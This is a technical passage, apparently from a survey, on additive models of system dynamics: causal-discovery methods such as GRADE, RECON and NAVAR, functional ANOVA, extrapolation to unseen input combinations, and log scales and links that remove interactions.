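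On ten simulated gene networks with interactions and unrecorded variables, GRADE beat NeRDS nine times, but its AUC for ranking true influences above false ones was only between 0.55 and 0.68, and guessing would score 0.5. In recordings from a mouse's visual cortex, the estimated networks for two pairs of similar stimuli had about 25 arrows each. One pair shared three arrows and the other shared two. Two random networks of that size would share at least three arrows with probability 0.07 and at least two with probability 0.26, so this is weak evidence that the arrows are real.

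GRADE's main practical fault is that it keeps too many weak curves. *Reconstruction of Enhanced Causal Omnidirectional Network (RECON)* (Niranda, McKenney and Fu, 2026) keeps the additive fit and adds a second filter. RECON measures the strength of each surviving curve by the size of its weights and rescales the strengths separately for each predicted variable. It then clusters the strengths, finds the largest relative gap between neighbouring clusters, and deletes every curve below that gap.

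Niranda and colleagues tested both methods on simulated systems, each with 200 subjects who started from different states. The results for the largest version of each system were:

| Simulated system | True arrows | GRADE: true found / false | RECON: true found / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 linear pairs, measured directly | 30 | 30 / 70 | 30 / 0 |
| 15 linear pairs, measured indirectly | 30 | 30 / 239 | 30 / 0 |
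| 6 linear triples, measured directly | 36 | 36 / 1 | 36 / 0 |
| 6 linear triples, measured indirectly | 36 | 36 / 148 | 35 / 1 |
| 15 pairs with interactions | 60 | 60 / 61 | 60 / 0 |

The last system, the Brusselator, models an oscillating chemical reaction and contains the product x²y. RECON's results are impressive, but the tests favour it. Every system consists of small separate blocks, so there may be a clear gap between real and spurious influences. In a system whose influences range gradually from strong to weak, the filter could delete real ones. The tests also used simulated readings that were frequent and evenly spaced.

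The main application had neither advantage. Niranda and colleagues analysed gut bacteria from patients before and after a blood stem-cell transplant, using irregular stool samples. With 25 bacterial families in each period, RECON inferred 42 influences before the transplant, 21 of them inhibitory, and 44 afterwards, 37 of them inhibitory. The researchers call these influences causal, but there is no known network to compare them with. The patients also took many drugs, and the fitted equations have no input for medication. The same omission made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data. The measurements are also shares of a total, so when one family's share grows, the combined share of the others must shrink, even if the bacteria do not affect one another. That may be why several of the estimated effects are near mirror images of each other.

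### Neural additive vector autoregression

Many systems respond to the past as well as to the present. A room's temperature may depend on the heating an hour ago. Bussmann, Nys and Latré (2020), in *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series*, gave each variable a neural network that takes in the variable's last K values, called a lag block. Each network puts out one contribution to every variable at the next time step, and the model, NAVAR, adds up the contributions:

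xj at time t = bj + Σi fij(last K values of xi) + noise

Past values of one variable can interact inside its block, but different variables cannot interact. For example, NAVAR can represent a variable that depends on the product of another variable's values two and four steps earlier. Bussmann and colleagues built an artificial system with this rule and identified which lags mattered by masking the older values. NAVAR could not represent the product of two different variables. They justify excluding such interactions by assuming that additive models usually approximate the joint effect of several series well.

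Lag blocks make the grid harder to read, because a function of five past values does not fit on one graph. *Path-Based Conditions for the Identifiability of Non-additive Nonlinear Networks with Full Measurements* (Vizuete and Hendrickx, 2025) calls a model with lag blocks additive and reserves "fully additive" for a model in which every lag has its own curve. A fully additive model can be plotted completely, but with five lags it needs five curves for each cell.

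NAVAR scores an influence by the standard deviation of its contributions over time. A contribution that alternates between −1 and 1 scores 1, and one that stays at 0.7 scores 0, because a constant carries no information about the other variable. This score is the square root of the variance-based importance measure for shape functions, so like that measure it understates strong but rare influences. During training, a penalty on the absolute size of the contributions pushes unnecessary ones towards zero.

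The score is meant to detect Granger causality, which means that one variable's past improves the prediction of another beyond what the remaining variables offer. This improvement supports the conclusion that the first variable causes the second only if no unrecorded variable affects both.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the scores on sets of 200 time series with known influences. On a simulated nonlinear system of 20 variables, NAVAR reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.66 for linear autoregression. On linear climate data it reached 0.80, while SLARAC, which uses linear models, reached 0.95. The two were almost equal on real river-flow data, at 0.94 and 0.93. On five simulated networks of 100 genes, the better of two NAVAR versions scored between 0.60 and 0.72, and the best of five other neural methods between 0.56 and 0.67. NAVAR found more of the links even though it forbids interactions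 and some of those competitors let all the variables interact. These tests measure whether a method finds the right influences, and a model can find them and still forecast poorly.

### Why the curves describe only one step

A planner needs predictions over many steps, and additivity usually does not survive them. Consider a system with two state variables, where one prime marks a value one step later and two primes a value two steps later:

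x′ = 0.9x + 0.1y²

y′ = 0.8y + 0.2x

Both rules are additive. Applying the first rule to the results of both gives x after two steps:

x″ = 0.9x′ + 0.1(y′)²

x″ = 0.9(0.9x + 0.1y²) + 0.1(0.8y + 0.2x)²

x″ = 0.81x + 0.004x² + 0.154y² + 0.032xy

The last term is an interaction. Raising the starting value of x from 0 to 10 adds 8.5 to x two steps later if y starts at 0, and 11.7 if y starts at 10. The four-point total is the difference between these two effects, 3.2. After three steps, the coefficient of xy grows to about 0.072 and a term in xy² appears.

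The interaction arises because the second rule adds x and y and the first rule then squares the sum. Applying a nonlinear function to a sum generally creates products of its terms. If every curve in the grid is a straight line, rollouts stay additive at any length. Vizuete and Hendrickx find the same nesting when they trace signals through a network, because a node's output, written in terms of the original inputs, contains one node's function inside another's.

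In Mountain Car's open valley, position and velocity interact over two steps even though each single step is exactly additive. The car's velocity changes its position, and gravity on the next step depends on that new position, so it depends on the old position and velocity together. For a coasting car, raising the starting velocity from 0 to 0.05 changes the velocity after one step by the same amount at positions −0.52 and −0.21. After two steps, the changes differ by about 0.00017, roughly a sixth of the engine's push.

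An auditor therefore cannot read the outcome of a plan from the grid, but can still account exactly for a single rollout. When the model predicts changes, the total change in a variable equals the sum of its curves' contributions over all the steps, so a table can show how much of the car's final speed came from the engine and how much from gravity. The table applies only to that rollout. Changing an early action also changes the later states and gravity's contributions there, so the engine's entry is not the speed the car would lose with the engine off. A bound on every possible rollout needs a separate proof.

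The interactions that build up over several steps also help with planning. In a single additive step, an action has the same effect in every state, so accelerating right is always the best way to increase the next velocity. But climbing the hill also takes well-timed pushes to the left. A planner can find them with an additive model because an action's effects depend on the state over several steps. Stacking several additive layers within one model widens the range of functions it can represent in the same way.

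### Interactions created by slow sampling

Suppose someone records the two-variable system only at every second step. The correct rule from one record to the next is the two-step formula, which has an xy term. A four-point test on these records would detect an interaction even though neither of the one-step rules contains one.

Continuous systems behave similarly. If x changes at the rate y² and y changes at the rate x, both rates are additive. But y² itself changes at the rate 2xy, so over a short interval h the change in x is approximately

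h y² + h² xy

The first term shrinks in proportion to h and the interaction in proportion to h². With x and y both equal to 1, the interaction is 10 per cent of the first term when h is 0.1 and 1 per cent when h is 0.01. An interaction in weekly records may therefore come from the mechanism or from the time between records.

Sampling more often reduces the problem but makes noise a larger share of each measured change. GRADE avoids part of this trade-off because it fits the rates directly, though it needs readings frequent enough to reconstruct the path between them. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers with a fixed budget must also choose between taking more readings in one experiment, which improves the smoothed trajectories, and running more experiments from different starting points, which makes the true influences easier to identify.

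### Uses in planning and control

No published planner or predictive controller seems to run its rollouts on a purely additive dynamics model. xFODE takes the control input that such a planner would need, but Keçeci and Kumbasar tested its predictions, not a controller. The most similar methods either allow some interactions or model something other than the next state.

In *State-Space Kolmogorov Arnold Networks for Interpretable Nonlinear System Identification*, Cruz, Renczes and colleagues (2025) combined a linear dynamics model with a network of one-variable functions. One test system was the Silverbox, an electronic circuit that behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The model's typical error was 0.0039 volts, compared with 0.0135 for the best linear model and 0.0003 for a black-box polynomial model, a type that suits this circuit. The plotted effect of position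 on the velocity update had the cubic shape that the circuit's equation predicts. However, the network has two layers, so its inputs can interact. Cruz and colleagues plotted the curve with the velocity and control input fixed at their averages, and it could look different at other values.

Two models of buildings use additivity more loosely. *Evaluating consumption effects of intelligent control algorithms for district heated buildings* (2026) fits a GAM to a building's heat balance, but includes an interaction by multiplying a curve of outdoor temperature by the strength of the sunshine. The model helps to evaluate control algorithms but does not choose actions. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) describes a model meant for reinforcement learning. Separate networks estimate the heat from the heating and cooling equipment and from outside disturbances, and another network predicts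 the temperature from their sum, so the final output need not be additive. Its developers varied the equipment's power from 4 to −4 kilowatts and confirmed that the predicted temperature responded.

Additivity can also apply to the controller's settings. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) predicts a controller's performance and safety by adding up terms that each involve only a few settings. A model that lets all the settings interact at once often learns slowly when only a few hardware trials are possible. In reinforcement learning, *NA²Q* (2023) uses an additive model in Q-learning for teams of agents. Q-learning estimates an action's long-term reward, not the state that follows it. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management* (2023) applies additive networks to stock decisions.

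## What is lost and gained when interactions are forbidden?

The four-point test shows whether two inputs interact, but not how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring the interaction. To measure the loss, an analyst has to split a function into the part that a sum of curves can represent and the remainder.

### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") is a way to make this split. For a function of two inputs, it has four terms:

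f(x, y) = f0 + f1(x) + f2(y) + f12(x, y)

If the inputs are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other, simple averaging gives every term:

1. f0 is the average of f over all inputs.
2. f1(x) is the average of f with x held fixed, minus f0. The term f2(y) is the same with y held fixed.
3. f12(x, y) is the remainder, f − f0 − f1 − f2, which is the interaction.

With more inputs, the procedure adds a term for every pair, every triple and so on. Ten inputs give 1,024 terms, of which a GAM keeps only the constant and the ten single-input curves. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the version for independent inputs to Hoeffding's 1948 work.

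Apart from the constant, each term averages zero over any one of its inputs. It follows that no two terms are correlated, so their variances add up to the variance of the whole function:

Var f = Var f1 + Var f2 + Var f12

### The closest sum of curves

Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, defined the closest additive approximation to a function as the sum of curves with the smallest average squared error. For independent inputs, this is f0 + f1 + f2. To see why, let g be any additive model and split its error into two parts:

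f − g = (f0 + f1 + f2 − g) + f12

The part in brackets is itself a constant plus one-variable functions, and f12 is uncorrelated with all of those. The product of the two parts therefore averages zero, which leaves

average of (f − g)² = average of (f0 + f1 + f2 − g)² + Var f12

Setting g to f0 + f1 + f2 makes the first term on the right zero, and no choice of g affects the second term, so this g is the closest additive model. Mathematicians call it a projection, because finding it is like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. This g is the foot of the perpendicular, and f12 is the perpendicular.

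The unavoidable error of an additive model is therefore the variance of the interaction terms. More data and more flexible curves cannot reduce it.

### A product on three ranges

Products are common in physical laws. For small steering angles, for example, a car's turning rate is roughly proportional to its speed times the steering angle. Let x and y be independent, each with mean m and variance s². Their product splits into

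xy = m² + m(x − m) + m(y − m) + (x − m)(y − m)

The two curves together have variance 2m²s², and the interaction has variance s⁴. The table gives results for two uniform inputs, where every value in the range is equally likely.

| Range of both inputs | Best additive fit | Variance of the curves | Variance of the interaction | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 0 |
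| 0 to 1 | x/2 + y/2 − 1/4 | 1/24 | 1/144 | 6/7, or 86% |
| 1 to 3 | 2x + 2y − 4 | 8/3 | 1/9 | 24/25, or 96% |

The law is the same in every row, but the graphs depend on the range of the inputs. On the range from −1 to 1, both graphs are flat lines, and an auditor who saw them might conclude that neither input matters. On the range from 1 to 3, both are steep straight lines.

A higher percentage also does not necessarily mean smaller errors. The interaction has the same variance on −1 to 1 as on 1 to 3, so the additive model's errors are the same size on both ranges. It scores 96 per cent on the higher range only because the outcome varies much more there.

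How much accuracy an additive model loses therefore depends on where the system operates. A car that is parking moves forwards and backwards and steers both ways, which resembles the case where both inputs range from −1 to 1. Steering left turns the car one way when it goes forwards and the other way when it reverses, so the average effect of steering is zero. On a road the car only moves forwards. If its speed ranges from 1 to 3 and its steering from −1 to 1, the best additive fit is 2y, which explains 92 per cent of the variance. In this fit, steering has the same effect at every speed, so at speed 3 the fit underestimates each turn by a third.

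A good average score can also hide large errors at joint extremes, where several inputs are far from their usual values at once. The fit for the range from 1 to 3 has an error of (x − 2)(y − 2), which has a typical size of 1/3 and reaches 1 only at the corners. If the system later moves to (5, 5), the straight lines predict 16, but the true value is 25. At (5, 2) the prediction is exactly right, even though x is just as far outside its training range, so checking one input at a time would not reveal the problem.

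### When the inputs are correlated

The inputs of a world model are rarely independent, because whoever recorded the data chose actions in response to the state. Drivers slow down before sharp bends, so their records contain few cases of high speed with a large steering angle.

When inputs are correlated, the averaging recipe can report an interaction that the function doesn't have. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) considers a purely additive function of two correlated inputs. One example is f = x + y, where x and y are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. When x is high, y tends to be high too, so the average of f with x held fixed is 1.5x. The recipe then gives curves of 1.5x and 1.5y and an interaction of −0.5x − 0.5y, although f has no interaction. The variances of these terms add up to 5.25, while the variance of f is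 3.

As Ferrere and colleagues recount, Hooker solved this problem in 2007 by choosing all the terms together, building on earlier work by Stone and Huang. The terms minimise the average squared error over the data, but each term must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its inputs. An interaction f12 therefore contains nothing that a curve of x or a curve of y could explain, though the two curves may be correlated with each other. For x + y, the result is the curves x and y and no interaction.

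The terms are unique if, for example, the data cover a box of input values with a density that is nowhere zero or infinite. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) notes that the terms can no longer be computed one after another. Ferrere and colleagues made the calculation more direct by building each term from polynomials divided by the data's density, so only the polynomials' weights have to be estimated. In their experiments, one- and two-variable terms often captured most of the variance in a trained model's output.

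When inputs are correlated, the closest additive model is still a projection, and with two inputs its error is the variance of f12. With three or more inputs, an interaction between x and y may be correlated with a third input z. The additive fit then includes part of that interaction in the curve for z, which lowers the error but means the curve no longer shows z's own effect.

Correlation can also make a large interaction almost invisible. Suppose x and y again follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. If they are independent, an additive fit to xy explains none of the variance. If their correlation is 0.9, the best additive fit is about 0.497(x² + y²) − 0.094, and it explains 98.9 per cent. The reason is the identity

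xy = x²/2 + y²/2 − (x − y)²/2

The last term contains the whole interaction, and it is small whenever x and y are nearly equal, as they are in almost all the data. The fit gives 3.9 at both (2, 2) and (2, −2), where the true values are 4 and −4. At (2, −2), each input is within its ordinary range, and only the combination is new.

Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, prove a related result for time-series models that include interactions. If the recorded inputs effectively lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than there are inputs, different sets of interactions can fit the records equally well but differ everywhere off that surface.

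### Planners and joint extremes

The unusual combinations where such errors occur may become more common after deployment, because a planner's search tends to favour actions whose results the model overestimates. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) calls this problem "model exploitation". It also affects hand-built simulators. Controllers tuned in them routinely exploit their differences from real physics, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026).

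In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a planner found a sequence of actions that, according to the learned model, would make a simulated humanoid float in mid-air. Exploitation of model errors was more common in systems where two moving bodies touch, such as a finger pushing a spinning object, because the dynamics change abruptly near contact. The model's average squared error poorly predicted how well a planner would perform with it.

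More planning can produce worse plans. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. With the standard planner, the model's confidence rose as the plans got worse.

Stronger optimisation does not always have this effect. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners and found that all overestimated their future rewards by about the same amount. A planner that combined random sampling with gradients, which show the direction of steepest improvement, exploited the model no more than one that used sampling alone.

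None of these experiments used an additive model, but there is reason to expect similar trouble from one, because a planner can maximise a sum of curves by picking the best value of each input separately. If it controls throttle and steering, the best predicted next step combines the best throttle with the best steering, even if the two were never recorded together. Nothing in an additive model therefore keeps the planner away from untested combinations.

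Suppose xy is the load on a component that breaks at 20, and the planner uses the fit from the range 1 to 3. The planner will accept a plan that reaches (5, 5), because the predicted load there is 16, but the real load is 25 and the component will break.

*SAFER* (2026) lists several ways to limit exploitation, including short rollouts that start from real data, penalties for uncertain predictions, and ensembles, groups of models whose disagreement can serve as a warning. These keep the planner where the model is reliable, but they also rule out any better plans outside that region. *Back on Track* (2026) restricts a robot's search to actions near those of its usual policy, and reports that this reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it.

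Ensembles are less useful against a missing interaction. If every member is additive and the data determine the curves well, all the members will make nearly the same prediction for an untested combination. At (2, −2), for example, they will all predict about 3.9, which will make the ensemble look confident.

Another remedy is to retrain the model on the planner's failures. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), one planner exploited a world model in which a robot's gripper could miss a cube and still pick it up. Better search could not fix this because the model itself was wrong. After the developers retrained the models on the failed attempts and then retrained the planners, success on the harder tasks rose from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with one world model and from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with another.

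Retraining an additive model mostly moves the error. If an analyst collects new data with x and y uniform between 1 and 5, the best additive fit to the product xy becomes 3x + 3y − 9. The prediction at (5, 5) improves from 16 to 21, but the true value is 25. At (1, 1), where the true value is 1, the prediction falls from 0 to −3. No additive model can match the product at all four corners of this range, so an analyst who needs that accuracy has to change the inputs or the outcome's scale, or add an interaction back to the model.

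### Learning from fewer records

An additive model makes these errors but needs far less data. Suppose an analyst divides the range of each of ten inputs into ten intervals and has 1,000 records. If the records are spread evenly, every interval of every input contains 100 records, which is enough to roughly estimate each input's curve. A model that allows all interactions has to estimate a value for each of the 10 billion combinations of intervals, nearly all of which contain no records.

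Stone turned this intuition into a theorem about how quickly the error shrinks as the number of records n grows. For a function of d inputs with smoothness p (roughly, the number of times it can be differentiated), the typical error of the best general methods shrinks in proportion to

n^(−p/(2p + d))

A large d makes the exponent small, so the error falls slowly. Stone proved that the curves of an additive model can achieve the rate for d = 1 however many inputs there are. *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* also offers a heuristic principle for sums whose terms each involve a few inputs: the number that matters is the largest number of inputs in any one term. For pairwise terms, this is two. With p = 2, the rates imply the following requirements:

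| Model | Error shrinks as | Records needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, any number of inputs | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times as many |
| Additive with pairwise terms | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Unrestricted, 5 inputs | n^(−2/9) | 23 times |
| Unrestricted, 10 inputs | n^(−1/7) | 128 times |
| Unrestricted, 20 inputs | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |

Horowitz and Mammen (2004), in *Nonparametric Estimation of an Additive Model with a Link Function*, showed that additive models keep this advantage when they include a known link function. For twice-differentiable curves, their method also converges at a rate of n^(−2/5), whatever the number of inputs.

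These results describe how fast the error shrinks, not how large it is. Each extra input adds a curve to estimate, and each curve has some error. The theorem also holds when the true function is not additive, but then the estimates approach the closest additive approximation rather than the truth. An additive model may still be more accurate than an unrestricted one when there are few records, because it learns faster. With enough records, the unrestricted model becomes more accurate, because its error keeps falling while the additive model's error cannot fall below the variance of the interactions. The number of records this takes depends on the system, and only experiments can show how large the difference in accuracy is in practice.

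### Predicting unseen combinations

An additive model can also make predictions for combinations that are missing from the data. The four records used earlier to demonstrate backfitting contain an example, because the car never coasted on the slope. In thousandths, the changes in velocity were:

| | Coast | Accelerate right |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the valley | 0 | 1 |
| Slope | not recorded | −1 |

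If the effects are additive, the engine contributes 1 everywhere, so coasting on the slope must change the velocity by −1 − 1 = −2, which is correct to the nearest thousandth. In general, the equation behind the four-point test gives any corner of a two-by-two table from the other three.

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, extended this idea to larger tables. A table can be drawn as a graph with a point for each row and each column, and a line between a row and a column whenever the data include their shared cell. If the lines connect all the points, an additive model has only one possible value for each missing cell. A ten-by-ten table has 100 cells, but 19 suitably placed ones determine all the rest.

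If the network is disconnected, the data do not determine the missing cells. One example is the extreme case of concurvity described earlier, in which the car only coasts at the bottom of the valley and only accelerates on the slope.

For continuous inputs, Dong and Ma proved a bound on how much the error can grow when the correlations between inputs change. They assumed that each pair of inputs is jointly normal and that each input's own distribution stays the same as in training. If the true function is additive, the average squared error grows by a factor of at most d/λ, where d is the number of inputs and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix in the training data. With two inputs, λ is 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation, so the error can grow by a factor of at most 20 if the training correlation is 0.9, and at most 200 if it is 0.99.

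An unrestricted neural network has no such limit. Dong and Ma showed that for any region well away from the training data, some two-layer network fits the data perfectly but has an arbitrarily large error in that region. More generally, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* that reliable prediction outside the support is infeasible without additional structure, such as additivity.

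In a simulation, Dong and Ma trained a sum of two neural networks, each with its own group of inputs, and a single network that received all the inputs. On data like the training data, the squared errors were almost equal, at 0.00100 for the sum and 0.00105 for the single network. When the correlations between the two groups changed, the sum's error rose to 0.00118, while the single network's rose to 0.01235. The test favoured the sum because Dong and Ma generated the true outcomes with a model of the same form.

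The guarantee covers only new combinations of familiar values. Each curve has no data beyond the observed range of its input, so the prediction at (5, 5) from data between 1 and 3 would have been a guess even without the interaction, which made it worse. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) shows that when a model is the sum of a simple function and a more complex one, its error is less sensitive to changes in how the inputs combine than to changes in the distribution of the complex function's input. This result also assumes that the true function is additive.

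### The missing corner

The assumption that inputs don't interact is hardest to check where the model depends on it most, at combinations of inputs missing from the data. The four-point test needs all four corners. If one is missing, any values at the other three fit an additive function, so more data from those three can't reveal an interaction.

Suppose the records for the left-hand wall in Mountain Car include three of the four cases tested earlier, but not the car that coasts left at 0.05 from position −1.19 and hits the wall. An additive model can fit those three cases perfectly, but it combines them to predict that the fourth car will continue through the wall at about 0.048.

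Dong and Ma's error bound for functions that are only approximately additive contains the same condition. If τ is the largest factor by which the squared difference between two additive models can grow, then

error on new data ≤ (8τ + 4)ε + 4τ × error on training data

Here ε is the squared error of some additive model close to the truth, averaged with equal weight on the training data and the new data. An analyst can estimate the error on the training data but has no records from which to estimate the error on the new data.

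Training error can be very misleading when the true function is the product of x and y and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The additive fit has an average squared error of 0.02 on the training data. If a planner then chooses x and y independently, with each keeping its original distribution, the error rises to 2.8, 140 times as much. If the true function were additive, the error could have risen to at most 20 times its training value.

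An analyst who can run experiments can measure a combination of inputs that is missing from the data. One accurate measurement there is enough to expose an interaction, and the combinations a planner prefers are a sensible place to start. But some combinations are missing because they are dangerous, such as a fast car next to a wall or an asthmatic patient with pneumonia who is sent home. In those cases, the evidence for additivity has to come from knowledge of the mechanism.

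## Can a change of variables or scale remove the interactions?

No sum of curves can reproduce the product xy, but log(xy) equals log x + log y, which is a sum of curves. Whether two inputs interact therefore depends partly on the scale on which the analyst measures the outcome.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a driver who has to cover 100 kilometres. Going from 40 to 50 km/h adds 10 km/h, and so does going from 60 to 70, so the starting speed and the increase do not interact when the outcome is the new speed. But going from 40 to 50 shortens the journey by 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 shortens it by only about 14, so the same two inputs interact when the outcome is travel time.

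### Predators and prey on a log scale

The predator-prey system used earlier to test GRADE does not have additive rates. With x prey and y predators, its general form is:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = dxy − cy

Prey multiply at rate a and predators die at rate c. The constants b and d set how fast predators kill prey and how much they gain from it. The two populations interact through the product xy.

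Now describe the same system by u = log x and v = log y. The rate of change of log x is the rate of change of x divided by x, so dividing the first equation by x and the second by y gives:

du/dt = a − by = a − b exp(v)

dv/dt = dx − c = d exp(u) − c

Both rates are now exactly additive. Each extra predator lowers the prey's proportional growth rate by b, however many prey there are. Two graphs show the whole system, one of the predators' effect on prey growth and one of the prey's effect on predator growth.

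The interaction disappears because the model now predicts proportional growth instead of growth in numbers. Replacing an input with its logarithm would not remove the interaction by itself, because any curve of log x is also a curve of x. More generally, changing the state variable from x to u = G(x) changes the predicted rate to du/dt = G′(x) × dx/dt, where G′ is the slope of G. If dx/dt is a function of x multiplied by a sum of curves, the analyst can make the new rate additive by choosing G so that its slope cancels that function.

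The logarithm is not always the right choice. Real predators can eat only so fast, and ecologists often represent this by dividing the killing term by 1 + kx:

dx/dt = ax − bxy / (1 + kx)

Taking logarithms leaves the term by / (1 + kx), in which prey and predators still interact. The variable u = log x + kx removes the interaction, because its rate of change is a + akx − by. But an analyst would have to know the form of the law to find that variable, and would also need a value for k.

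The log scale has drawbacks. An error of 0.1 in log x is an error of about 10 per cent in x, which is one animal in a population of 10 and 1,000 in a population of 10,000. Zero has no logarithm, so the model can never predict extinction, which may be the outcome a planner most needs to avoid. Slow sampling would also reintroduce an interaction in a model fitted to weekly counts, as it does in other systems with additive rates.

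### Products and the log link

Under a logarithmic link, contributions multiply on the outcome's own scale, so the link removes interactions between inputs that multiply. For the product of two inputs x1 and x2 between 1 and 3, the curves log x1 and log x2 fit exactly, whereas the best plain sum is wrong by 1 at the corners of that range. Luce and Narens (1983) note that classical physics conventionally multiplies two quantities to get a third, and that the logarithm gives an equally satisfactory representation as a sum. Taking the logarithm of each outcome requires every outcome to be positive, but a logarithmic link requires this only of the expected outcome, so individual counts can be zero.

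With a link, the auditor can no longer read an effect in the outcome's own units from one curve. In the pneumonia model, a contribution of 1 to the log-odds raises a risk of 10 per cent to 23 per cent, and a risk of 50 per cent to 73 per cent. The inputs therefore interact in the number of deaths even though they do not interact in log-odds.

### Interactions that no link can remove

An object moves at speed v in a direction θ, measured as an angle from due east. Its eastward speed is v·cos(θ):

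| | θ = 60° | θ = 120° |
|---|---|---|
| v = 10 | 5 | −5 |
| v = 20 | 10 | −10 |

Going faster increases the eastward speed at 60° and decreases it at 120°. Suppose some increasing link g made this additive, so that g(v·cos(θ)) = p(v) + q(θ). An increasing link preserves order, so p(20) must be greater than p(10) to fit the values at 60°, but smaller to fit those at 120°. No such link can satisfy both. The same argument applies whenever one input reverses the direction of another's effect, as happens to steering when a car goes into reverse.

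The range of the data matters here too. A log link works if the object always heads within 90° of due east, because the cosine is then positive. Taking the logarithm of the absolute value would give a sum for almost every heading, but it would remove the sign that distinguishes east from west.

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, because they measure things like the share of correct answers to learn about something hidden, such as memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined people tested after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions, with scores that fall further in one condition than in the other. Forgetting in that condition could plausibly be faster, equally fast or slower, depending on how the amount remembered translates into correct answers, which nobody knows exactly. Loftus drew on the theory of conjoint measurement, which Luce and Tukey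 had published in 1964. It gives conditions under which a rescaling can make every entry in a table the sum of a row effect and a column effect. An interaction is called removable if some increasing transformation eliminates it.

In a two-by-two table, the only interactions that can't be removed are crossovers. Loftus counts as a crossover any case where an input's effect changes direction or disappears. This happens at Mountain Car's left-hand wall. In the middle of the valley, a car coasting left at 0.06 stays faster than one coasting at 0.05. At position −1.19, both hit the wall and their next velocity is zero. An increasing link cannot turn a difference into a tie, so no such link can remove this interaction.

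Larger tables can contain interactions that no link removes even though nothing changes direction. Loftus gives this example of hypothetical scores:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column rises from bottom to top. Suppose a link made the table additive, and let each letter stand for its contribution on the new scale. Since 0.70 is greater than 0.65, r + b > q + c. Since 0.45 is greater than 0.35, q + a > p + b. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling q and b gives r + a > p + c. But the table has 0.50 for r and a, and 0.55 for p and c, so no link can make the table additive. Measurement theorists call this a failure of double cancellation.

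With three inputs, even a simple formula can have interactions that no link removes. An electric car's power use is roughly its driving force times its speed, plus the power of its heater, so it rises with each input. A log link would make the product additive, but taking the logarithm of the whole sum makes the heater interact with force and speed. No other link works either. If contributions add up on some scale, the relative effect of two inputs cannot depend on a third, because the link scales both effects by the same factor. In the car, one extra newton of force uses as much power as one extra watt of heating at 1 metre per second, but as much as 30 extra watts at 30 metres per second.

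### Inputs made by hand

An analyst who knows the formula can build it into the inputs. If w = v·cos(θ) is an input, the eastward distance covered in a short time step is w times the length of the step, so its graph against w is a straight line. For the electric car, the inputs can include force times speed and the heater's power. This moves the interaction out of the curves and into a formula, which an auditor can also read.

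The formula has to be right, however. Suppose the compass is off by 5 degrees, so that the true eastward speed is v·cos(θ + 5°). At 20 metres per second and a compass reading of 90°, w is zero, but the object is moving west at 1.7 metres per second. No curve of w can correct this, because w is also zero when the object stands still. Adding v·sin(θ) as another input solves the problem, since

v·cos(θ + 5°) = 0.996 v·cos(θ) − 0.087 v·sin(θ)

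The model can then learn the two weights from data even if the size of the compass error is unknown, but the analyst must already have suspected an error of that kind.

A world model has to predict every state variable, and variables that simplify one prediction may complicate another. Suppose the analyst replaces speed and heading with eastward and northward speed. Changes in position are then additive. But air resistance slows a vehicle in proportion to the square of its total speed. With speed and heading as the state, this is a single curve of speed. With the two components, the eastward slowdown is

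k × eastward speed × √(eastward speed² + northward speed²)

which is an interaction. The analyst can avoid choosing by predicting speed and heading and computing the components as extra inputs at every step of a rollout.

An input can also encode contact. In Mountain Car, let w be the velocity the car would have without the left-hand wall whenever that velocity would carry it past position −1.2, and zero otherwise. Subtracting w from the open-valley formula gives the correct velocity at the wall, and the model is again a sum of curves. But computing w requires the valley's equations and the wall's position, so the analyst has to write the hardest part of the world model by hand, leaving only the easy part to be learned.

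### Variables learned from images

When the observations are camera images, the state variables come from an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. In principle, training could favour encoders whose variables follow additive rules.

An additive rule for learned variables may tell an auditor very little, though. For example, a pendulum that swings without friction or a motor can be described by its energy and the time since it last passed the lowest point moving right. The energy never changes, and the time increases by one second per second until the next pass. Both are easy to plot, but the graphs contain nothing about gravity or the pendulum's length. That information is in the encoder, which works out the energy and the time from an image.

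An encoder can also create interactions that the physical system does not have. The open valley in Mountain Car is exactly additive in position and velocity. Suppose an encoder instead outputs z1 = position + 10 × velocity and z2 = position − 10 × velocity, which contain the same information. Position is then (z1 + z2)/2, so gravity depends on cos(1.5 z1 + 1.5 z2), which is not the sum of a curve in z1 and a curve in z2.

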